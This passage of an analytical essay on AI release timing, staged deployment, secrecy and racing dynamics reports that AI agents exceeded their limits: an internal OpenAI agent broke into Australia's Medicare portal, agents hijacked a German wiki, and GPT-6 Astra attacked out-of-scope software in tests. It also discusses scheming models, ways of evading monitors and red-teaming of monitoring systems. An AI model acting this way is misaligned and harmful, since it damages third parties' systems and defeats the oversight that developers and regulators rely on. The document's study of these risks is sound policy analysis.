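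These results depend on the size of the loss. If a bad system loses *L* per period, release with recall is worth 18 − 0.1*L*, while waiting for the perfect test is worth 9, so waiting is better once *L* exceeds 90. At a loss of 100, release with recall is worth 8, because the recall comes only after a full period of damage. Without recall, waiting is better once *L* exceeds 45. When *L* is between 45 and 90, release has a positive expected value by the usual calculation, but it is still a mistake if nobody can undo it and a good test is on the way.

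Weaker tests also become worth waiting for as the possible harm grows. If the loss is 80, a developer that cannot recall the system should wait even for a test that catches just over one in eight bad systems.

Developers and governments can partly choose which row of the table applies to them by building recall systems and better tests in advance. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* argues more broadly that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should favour radical efforts to keep options open.

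### Gradual adoption across an economy

The two-period example has one developer and one release. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy, whose many sectors all start with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses (a "disaster" in the model). It then does damage in every sector that uses it, in proportion to how capable it has become, and some of those sectors can't switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after learning that chatbots harm pupils.

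Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Each year without one makes it less likely, and people learn this at the same speed whether all sectors have switched to the new system or none has. A sector should switch when its extra output this year exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back after a disaster. That loss is the chance of a disaster this year, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times everything it would lose afterwards. The best plan is therefore to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as confidence grows.

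In an example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and that, if it is, it arrives after 20 years on average. They also assume a 50% chance that a sector gets stuck with the new technology, and damage of one to five times the sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

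A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. If it causes a disaster, it will be more capable by then and do more damage. More of its benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up only a small share of them.

But the delays are long partly because the model assumes the two technologies start out equally good, so a sector that switches on the first day takes on a risk and gains nothing. In the 2.6% case, the model's formula keeps every sector on the old technology for about 18 years. A system that already does a job much better than the old technology would justify an earlier start, at least where it can do little damage. This objection weakens the 40-year figure more than it weakens the case for going slowly.

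Other assumptions can reverse the result. If the damage is smaller than the new technology's output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman also accept that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse, and that early use might teach people about the dangers.

Private firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. The same thing happens in the two-period example. If the system can't be recalled, society should wait for the test, because waiting is worth 9 and releasing now is worth 8. But if the developer bears only a fifth of any loss, releasing now is worth 16 to it, so it won't wait. Acemoglu and Lensman's remedies include taxes on use and a rule that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a longer record. Both need someone who can control where people use the system, which nobody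 can do once its weights are public.

### What delay costs

Acemoglu and Lensman count the output lost by waiting, whereas the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts the years of life lost. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) says he thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He notes that 170,000 people die every day, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition.

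In his simplest calculation, people would live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence, and about 1,400 more if superintelligence held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, the launch raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

This threshold depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same formula would put the limit at 33%. Using an average also leaves out how people feel about such gambles. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. When he accounts for this reluctance, the best launch date usually moves later.

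In Bostrom's more detailed models, the risk falls as researchers work on safety, and the best delay is typically less than ten years. The delay is longest when safety improves fairly slowly, because fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary and very slow progress makes waiting of little use. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after developers have a system that is ready to launch, because researchers can then study the actual system. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

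In one version, researchers also run safety tests during the pause. A system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe passes each test 80% of the time, so the tests expose very dangerous systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still help, because the developer can launch early after a run of passes and wait longer after failures, rather than keep to a fixed launch date.

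Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. Extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing, and a calculation that included them could favour a much longer delay. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Haggstrom finds Bostrom's support for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy, but he lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, work might move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes, and a pause that came too early could make people less willing to accept one later.

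These figures are of little help in deciding whether to hold back one of today's models for three months. Such a delay would lead to deaths on the scale Bostrom describes only if it also delayed the medical breakthroughs he has in mind. It may not delay them at all if researchers can keep using the model inside the company or under restricted access. But he is right that those who ask for a delay should say what will be lost by waiting and what they expect to learn.

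### The case for learning through use

Developers have long argued that some lessons come only from real use. In 2022 OpenAI described its experience with GPT-3, which it had offered as a hosted model since 2020. Before the release, it had worried a good deal about political disinformation. The misuse it found included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies, and some of it was unexpected or more common than expected. A year later OpenAI argued that no amount of testing could predict every way people would use or abuse its systems, and that gradual releases give society time to adjust.

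In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the danger becomes clear with time alone, a process the economist Joshua Gans calls "lab learning". In reply, Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) assumes that harm shows only when people adopt the technology, and that it shows sooner the more they use it. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in *Economic Policy*, gives disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of effects that are hard to assess without real deployment.

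If a developer learns nothing by waiting, as Gans assumes, release can be right even when the expected harm in the first period exceeds the expected benefit. In the two-period example with a loss of 100, the first period has an expected value of −1. If recall works, the second is worth 9, so release is worth 8 in total. A developer that waits would still do best not to release in the second period, so waiting is worth 0.

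If recall doesn't work, the developer can try the system on some users first. Suppose that the loss is 50 again, that waiting would reveal nothing, and that the trial users would be stuck with the system if it turned out to be bad. If a trial with a tenth of the users always shows whether the system is good, it is worth 8.9, compared with 8 for full release. The trial itself adds 0.4, releasing a good system to everyone afterwards adds 9, and the chance that trial users are stuck with a bad one subtracts 0.5.

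A small trial is worth much less if it usually misses the fault. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a bad system equals the share of users who have it, so a trial with 10% of users misses 90% of bad systems and is worth only 4.85. The best trial would include 90% of users and be worth 8.05, hardly better than releasing to everyone. A developer that proposes a small trial should therefore explain why it expects the fault to appear among so few people.

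Fisher and Hanemann had raised the same issue about land. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, but biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without cutting the forest down. They thought most environmental decisions were more like the forest example, because research could provide the information without development.

Developers can look for many dangerous abilities before release, but they need real use to learn about people's habits and about small faults that show up over millions of tasks. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope software in simulations that involved no customers. Anthropic, however, saw Claude Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour only in internal use, and OpenAI could not have learned from laboratory tests what spammers would find profitable.

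The case for learning through use is strongest for harms that are frequent, visible and fairly minor. It is weakest for a rare catastrophe, because years of use may pass without one and the first clear evidence may be the catastrophe itself. The people harmed may also be neither the developer nor its customers. Gans himself, in Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small-scale experiments to find harms while people can still limit the damage.

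Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a similar policy in which a regulator first chooses between immediate release and a controlled trial, then uses what it has learned to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. They argue that a tax on harm would not be enough, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each of them believes.

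### Three staged releases

Staged release lets developers learn some of what they would learn from full release, at a fraction of the risk. Each step should last long enough for faults to appear and resemble the next step closely enough for the developer to learn something about it. The developer must also be willing to stop if the results are bad. Three releases by OpenAI and Anthropic met these conditions to very different degrees.

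OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. It published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights, in February. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. Between releases, OpenAI looked for misuse, built a detector for the model's text and let outside researchers study the risks.

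OpenAI learned some useful things while holding back the full model. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next size down, so withholding the full model was not preventing much. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

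But OpenAI could not tell from nine months without much misuse what people would do with the text over the following years, or reliably predict from a small version what a larger one would do. It also could not take back any version it had published.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies and organisations, but not to the general public, mainly so that flaws in important software could be found and repaired before attackers had a comparable tool. This limited release answers Sunstein's worry about withholding such a model fairly well, since some defenders get its help while criminals do not. Anthropic also wanted to develop better safeguards before it offered models of this ability more widely.

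Anthropic could learn from security professionals how well the model finds flaws and how it behaves in long, difficult tasks on real code. It could not learn much about misuse from them, because it had chosen them for being unlikely to misuse the model. A few dozen careful organisations are also a poor sample of the millions of people who might use a later version, many of whom would give it vague instructions and never check its work. Still, Anthropic kept the weights, so it could stop at this step and withdraw access.

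OpenAI limited both who could use GPT-6 Astra and what they could do with it. It released the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026, and said paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would get access over the coming days. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking. Only a small group of testers got the model's full cyber abilities, and OpenAI planned to widen that group later.

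OpenAI can learn from the public version whether its safeguards withstand many users, including hostile ones, and from the testers what the model does with fewer restrictions. Neither source shows what hostile users would do with the model's full abilities, which is what OpenAI would most need to know before removing the restrictions. The few days between the release to the first organisations and the release to the wider public were also far too short to reveal rare faults or those that appear only in long projects. AISI did not publish its finding about Astra's attacks on out-of-scope software until 28 September, more than three weeks after the rollout began.

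## What secrecy hides, and from whom

Premise 3 is that the people who could check a system do not see enough of it. In a staged release the developer learns from every step, but regulators, customers and rivals learn only what the developer or an outside tester passes on. The developer may keep quiet about a model's existence, its abilities, its test results, its use inside the company, or the incidents it has caused.

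Some of what outsiders don't know isn't secret, because the developer doesn't know it either. Openness helps only when someone inside the company knows something that someone outside could act on.

### Five kinds of secret

Regulators can't ask about a model if they don't know it exists. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes a circular problem. To establish that its rules cover a company, a regulator needs facts such as how much computing power went into training, but it may have no right to demand them until it has established this. A government with few inspectors then can't decide where to send them. Secrecy also hides the model from rivals, which is often the developer's reason for it.

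A developer may also announce a model without revealing how much more it can do than the last one. If the model is much better at hacking, hospitals and banks won't know how urgently to repair their old software. Anthropic was fairly open about this with Claude Mythos Preview. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic published detailed benchmark results and described a large jump in hacking ability before releasing the model.

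Test results matter most to customers and outside researchers. OpenAI and AISI disagreed about whether GPT-6 Astra kept to its limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a company choosing between the two models needed more than a one-line summary. It needed to know both sets of results, how many times the testers had tried, whether the safeguards were on, and how often the model seemed to recognise the test.

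A company can hide its internal use of a model even from its own directors. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a possible arrangement in which the chief executive and other top managers have access to a new model but the board does not. A board that doesn't know how much of the company's work the model is doing can't sensibly decide whether the safety team is big enough.

When a developer hides an incident, the victim can't repair the damage and other developers don't know to look for the same fault. After news of the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar intrusions into Australian government websites, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. It found none, but it would have had less reason to look if nobody had disclosed the break-in.

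### Models at work inside the company

Internal deployment can involve all five kinds of secrecy at once. Only the company's staff use the model, so it doesn't attract the attention that a product does. When a company sells a model, customers complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it, whether or not the company cooperates.

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, says that the whole company, a few teams or a small circle of leaders could have access to such a model. With a small circle, fewer people could misuse the model, but fewer might notice that something is wrong. Some staff may be able to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each request, and could use it to tell the model to act in their own interest. Other AI systems may also use the model, with or without a person watching.

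The model's work could range from answering occasional questions to running whole projects. Stix and colleagues worry most about a developer using it to build the next model, which could lead to a cycle:

1. The developer's best model writes code and runs experiments for its successor.
2. The successor is better at this work, so the developer gives it more of the work and more authority.
3. Staff check a smaller share of what it does, and understand less of the result.
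4. The cycle repeats and gets faster, while the public sees only the older models on sale.

Governments that judge progress from public releases would then prepare for the wrong level of ability. A scheming model, one that secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend, could also use the cycle to gather computing power for itself or sabotage research meant to make later models safer. Even if the models did as they were told, the few people who controlled them could, unseen by outsiders, gain enough power to threaten democratic institutions.

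These are scenarios, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about how companies use their models internally. There is some evidence for the first step of the cycle, though it is not evidence of scheming or of a plot by executives. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average, and OpenAI's statement that its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug Codex's own training.

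Most definitions of internal deployment cover only models that nobody outside the company can use. Charnock and colleagues instead include any model that does privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the systems that run other models. This definition seems better for an inspector, because a model on public sale may do far riskier work inside the company, where it has access to the training code, than it does for any customer.

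### The Medicare portal case

Nobody outside OpenAI could use the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal. It lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and OpenAI had set it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried to get non-public data from another agency and failed. It then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

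The break-in happened on 18 June 2026 US time (early on 19 June in Canberra). OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 55 days later. The team found it only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted a review of earlier training and testing. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, did not discover it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that it might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

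OpenAI sent that email on 10 September, 29 days after it had documented the break-in. For those 29 days, it knew about a flaw in a government server while the agency that could fix it was unaware. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

The government then lost more time. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for public tip-offs, which Services Australia checked once a day. The agency's security centre worked around the clock, but its staff saw the email only after almost 36 hours. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. It also reports that the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam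 Altman, that month, and that Marles said Altman did not mention the break-in.

Kwon apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, and that staff had seen the break-in as a technical matter to raise with technical people. Waiting for the facts makes some sense before announcing a break-in publicly, but much less before warning the victim. Services Australia needed only the server's name and the time of the break-in to start searching its own records.

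OpenAI has since made changes to shorten both delays. It now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for unexpected contact with the internet, so that it notices break-ins sooner. It also notifies victims before it fully understands what happened. Kwon said these changes had let it warn the state of New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours. That is much faster than 84 days, but it is only one case, and it happened while parliament was scrutinising the company.

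OpenAI is also looking for older cases, in a review that goes back to November 2025, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Information Age reports that the review covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 specialised chips and costs more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. A smaller developer might not be able to afford such a review, which is a good reason to monitor agents while they run.

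### What outsiders can find without the developer's help

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) examined whether outsiders could detect an AI system operating beyond human control. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 14 specialists and listed 12 traces that such a system might leave. The most promising included conversations that users publish online, unexpected connections between computers, and differences between what a system tells its operators and what it does.

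Outsiders can already collect some of these traces. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has documented hundreds of incidents from published conversations. But an internal agent produces no published conversations. Bollinger and colleagues say that many of the most informative traces, such as detailed records of what a model did, are private. They think it is hard for outsiders to detect a system's unexpected connections, but that it would be much easier if regulators had access to private data.

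Bollinger and colleagues also suggest monitoring traffic to the few cloud companies that run most frontier models. Those companies could spot unusual activity, though they aren't currently the ones looking for safety problems. The researchers don't think public information alone can reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, even with better monitoring. Outsiders would therefore still depend on developers to report many incidents.

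### What the law makes developers report

In another incident, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki, and the company discussed this publicly only after Reuters had reported it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Fortune (2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when the report had arrived.

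Three laws address part of this problem. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU AI Act sets duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can sign a voluntary code of practice that details one way to comply.

| Law | What developers report | To whom | How fast | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
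| SB 53, California | Critical safety incidents; summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days for incidents, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries every quarter | Covered, but the law does not define "extensive" internal use |
| RAISE Act, New York | Much the same, plus a registration that the developer renews every two years | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours for incidents, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries every quarter | Covered, with the same undefined term |
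| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents; a safety framework; a detailed report on each model placed on the market | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days for incidents, depending on severity | Probably covered, but in less detail |

The European deadlines come from the code, though Fortune attributes them to Article 55 of the Act. The article itself requires reports "without undue delay".

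These laws would probably have done little for Services Australia. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly, as death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A break-in at a statistics portal doesn't obviously fit any of these. That may be what Fortune meant when it said no US law requires OpenAI to disclose such incidents. Reports under SB 53 and the RAISE Act also go to a state office, which can pass them to other American authorities. Neither law requires the developer to tell the organisation that its agent broke into.

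Even a strict deadline shortens only the time between documenting an incident and reporting it. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare break-in within 72 hours of documenting it, the Australians would have known 26 days sooner, but they would still have waited 58 days. With a 15-day deadline, they would have known 14 days sooner.

A reporting deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident can also reward the developer for not looking. Suppose two developers each have ten reportable incidents a year. One reads all its agents' records and reports ten, while the other reads a tenth of them and reports about one, so the careless developer appears much safer. Regulators could correct for this by asking each developer how much of its agents' activity it reviews and how soon after the activity occurs.

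*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, which reviewed these laws as they stood in January 2026, finds further weaknesses in how they treat internal use. Developers largely decide when a model has changed enough to need a new assessment. A company might assess a model in January and then train it on the company's code every day in February. By March the model could be much better at navigating the company's systems, but if each change was small, none may have led to a new assessment. The American laws require a summary every quarter, but not the data behind it, and give the regulator no way to check it.

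The European rules seem to cover most internal use because they apply to systems that a company puts into service for itself, although key boundaries remain untested. The exemption for scientific research is narrow and should not cover a company that uses a model to speed up commercial development. But developers must provide the detailed model report only when they place a model on the market. If a model stays inside the company, the AI Office mainly gets a general description of the company's safety procedures.

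A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand a model's code, training data and weights, but the department would still have to know which company to ask. The bill also defines deployment as giving access to outsiders, so its ban on deploying a model that doesn't meet the rules would not cover one used only inside the company.

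### Employees who report concerns

Because regulators see so little of internal use, an employee may be the only person who can tell them that a summary is misleading. SB 53 requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for concerns and to send monthly updates on what they have done about each one. It protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger, even if the company has broken no law. But the statute may not protect an engineer on another team who finds the same evidence.

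The version of the RAISE Act that *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* examined had no equivalent whistleblower protection. In Europe, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers a much wider group than SB 53, including contractors and former employees, but it protects reports of unlawful conduct, so it may not cover someone who reports a worrying practice that the AI Act permits.

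Legal protection for whistleblowers helps only if someone sees the problem, understands that it matters and is willing to risk their career to report it. If a company restricts a model to a few senior people for security reasons, it also reduces the number of potential whistleblowers. An engineer may also see only one stage of a project and not know that the model has unusual permissions elsewhere.

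### Reasons to keep secrets

Some secrets protect the public. A detailed account of how a tester got a model to design a dangerous virus could help someone else do it. Charnock and colleagues warn that publishing exactly how a company monitors its agents could help attackers, or a misaligned model, avoid the monitoring. Developers also have to protect their models' weights, and details of their security would help a thief. A model that a company keeps for its own research may be more capable than anything on sale, which makes it an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service.

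Trade secrets are a weaker but still legitimate reason for secrecy. If a company disclosed what share of its computing power goes to internal research, rivals might infer that a big training run has begun. But a company can call almost anything a trade secret. Tran (2026) notes in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that Article 78 of the EU AI Act allows disclosure only where "strictly necessary", without defining the phrase, and that companies can claim confidentiality with little proof.

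Companies also keep secrets to avoid embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues count damage to reputation among the risks of disclosure, and they note that a company forced to publish what it finds may stop looking. Disclosure rules therefore need care, but they shouldn't let companies hide bad results, which are often the ones outsiders most need.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that the effects of openness depend on what developers are open about. He thought that publishing more code and research would mostly benefit society in the short term, because more people could use it. Over the longer term, however, openness about code, science and possibly abilities could tighten the race to build advanced AI. A developer with a year's lead can spend six months on safety and still finish first. If its published code lets rivals catch up to within two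 months, the same delay costs it the race. (Knowing how far rivals have got can also raise the risk, even if nobody shares any code.)

Bostrom considered openness about safety measures and goals beneficial in both the short and the long term. His argument therefore gives developers a reason to protect the methods that make a model powerful, but little reason to hide a failed safety test or a break-in. It also mainly concerns what rivals can learn, and a developer can show a regulator its training plans without publishing them.

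### Showing an inspector what the public does not see

Most of these objections are much weaker if disclosure is graded, so that the public gets a summary and an inspector gets the details. Charnock and colleagues propose this for internally deployed models. Their list covers what the models can do, what the company uses them for, what safety measures are in place, and who makes the rules. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions that they think would be useful without burdening companies much:

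- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor for, and what will it do if it finds some?
- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is especially useful because its answer can be a number that outsiders track over time. If the share fell from 90% to 30% in a year, the public would know that people were losing control of the work without learning anything about how to build the model.

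Charnock and colleagues leave open exactly what belongs in the public summary. For the five kinds of secret, a reasonable division might look like this:

| Kind of secret | What the public sees | What an inspector sees |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | That the model exists, after a short delay | The same, before staff start using it widely |
| Abilities | Any large jump, in general terms | Full results, including dangerous ones |
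| Test results | Failure rates and test conditions | The tasks and the model's complete answers |
| Internal use | Kinds of task, and how much people review | Records of what the model did and what it could access |
| Incidents | What happened, once the victim is safe | The first report, at the same time as the victim |

Outside testers have done some of this work. A member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. AISI and its American counterpart examined non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters. Charnock and colleagues report that in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their strongest internal models, and METR assessed the risks across all of them. These exercises make it hard to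 argue that no outsider can inspect such systems without giving away trade secrets.

Other industries go further. American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants, and drug companies must submit their trial plans before testing on people. Tran notes that drug regulators never needed a full explanation of how a medicine works. They relied on trials, approval in stages and monitoring after sale, an approach that also suits a technology whose makers can't fully explain it.

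How much an inspection reveals depends on the inspector's access. A developer that chooses which records to hand over can leave out the worst, and if the inspection is voluntary, the developer can end it. Charnock and colleagues recognise that reports are hard to verify, but they think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later be used against them. That is too optimistic for internal models, because a misleading record can be used against the developer only if someone discovers the truth, which could take years if the model never leaves the company.

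Permanent inspectors would be harder to mislead. In November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed placing independent safety monitors inside AI companies, according to ASPI's *US officials find no cyberattack behind a week of outages* (2026). They would still need enough expertise and computing power to run their own tests. Spies would target them, and they would need security clearance for classified government work. The public would have to trust their judgement without seeing most of the evidence. Inspectors could make that trust reasonable by publishing what they asked for and what the developer refused, even when they couldn't publish what they found.

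An inspector who read only OpenAI's incident reports in July 2026 would not have learned of the Medicare break-in, because OpenAI hadn't yet noticed it. To find it, the inspector would have had to take a sample of the agents' records and check them independently. A foreign government such as Australia's can't even send inspectors into a Californian company without the company's consent. It can make disclosure a condition of selling AI services to Australians, but that gives it little leverage over a model the company doesn't sell.

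## How competition affects the decision to release

Premise 4 is that the people who decide whether to release a system face pressure to release it early. A developer that spends three more months testing a model may lose customers, staff and investors to a rival that doesn't. All the developers might prefer to wait, but none of them can check that the others are waiting too. Caution can also help a developer compete, because few customers want an agent that breaks into other people's computers.

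### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*. The team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of how careful the other teams were.

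Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.2, both know this, and their enmity is 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7, its score (capability minus safety) is 0.9. The other team can beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which gives it almost a 30% chance of success instead of none. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its safety to 0.4, because its rival then couldn't overtake it even by dropping every precaution. The leader therefore wins, but with a 60% chance of disaster.

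With an enmity of 0.5, the weaker team gains less by overtaking, so the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8. In general, the leader's safety level equals its capability lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level, *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

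If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1. If every team knows everyone's capability and *μ* is at least *e*, the average chance of disaster is

1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*μ* − *e*)^(*n*+1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*^*n*).

For two teams with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or about 42%. The table shows this and other cases with *μ* = 2.

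| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. Information about rivals' progress also raises it, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions, while a team without such information has to choose one level of precaution for every situation.

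In some cases, though, adding teams or giving them more information can lower the risk. If capability counts for more (*μ* = 4), enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%. This happens because only weak teams cut their precautions in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. When capability and enmity are both low, telling teams about their rivals can also be safer than letting each know only about itself.

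The information in this model is about capability. A developer that learns its rival has a much better system may hurry, but one that learns its rival is still testing may feel able to wait. This is another reason to give detailed capability results to an inspector and not to competitors.

Armstrong and colleagues' results depend on strong assumptions. Their model has a single race in which the winner takes everything, but real developers release new systems every few months, and one that comes second may still keep most of its customers. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, whereas some real precautions improve the product. A commenter in the forum discussion *AI arms race* objected that teams would need some kinds of safety for their systems to work in the real world at all. The model has no courts, regulators or customers to punish a careless winner, and its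 teams can't make binding agreements.

The percentages are therefore not forecasts. But the model explains why even a team that fears a disaster might cut its precautions, and why it would cut them most when the race is close and coming second is worth almost nothing.

### When one optimist is enough

Having many developers can lead to a bad release even when they aren't rivals. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom can act without the others' consent. Each estimates whether the action would do good, and each may be wrong. The person with the most optimistic estimate will be the one who acts. In 1859, for example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought a few rabbits could do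 little harm.

Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, and each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one releases it. With ten developers the chance of release rises to 65%, even though each is as careful as before.

The developers' errors may not be independent. If they all rely on the same flawed test, they are right or wrong together, and the chance of a bad release falls back to 10%, but when it happens, all five release. In an intermediate case, a common test has a 5% chance of misleading everyone, and separate errors raise each developer's total chance of error to 10%. The chance that at least one releases is then about 28%.

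Sharing evidence helps much more. If the five developers vote and abide by the majority, they release the dangerous model only when at least three of them are wrong, which happens 0.9% of the time. They could also average their estimates. Suppose the release would do 1 unit of harm, and each developer's estimate is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. There is a 58% chance that at least one of the five thinks the release would do good, but only a 1.3% chance that their average estimate shows a benefit.

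Developers that can't talk to each other can still correct for the unilateralist's curse by requiring a larger expected benefit before they act. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, where errors are the same size and good and bad initiatives are equally common, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four.

Letting any developer veto a release creates the opposite problem. If each of the five developers has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, at least one will block it 41% of the time. A majority vote would block it only 0.9% of the time.

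The unilateralist's curse applies best when one developer's release decides the outcome for everyone. If four developers withhold a model that can design viruses and a fifth publishes the weights of a similar one, the first four achieve little by their caution. The curse applies less well to a hosted model, which its provider can still withdraw.

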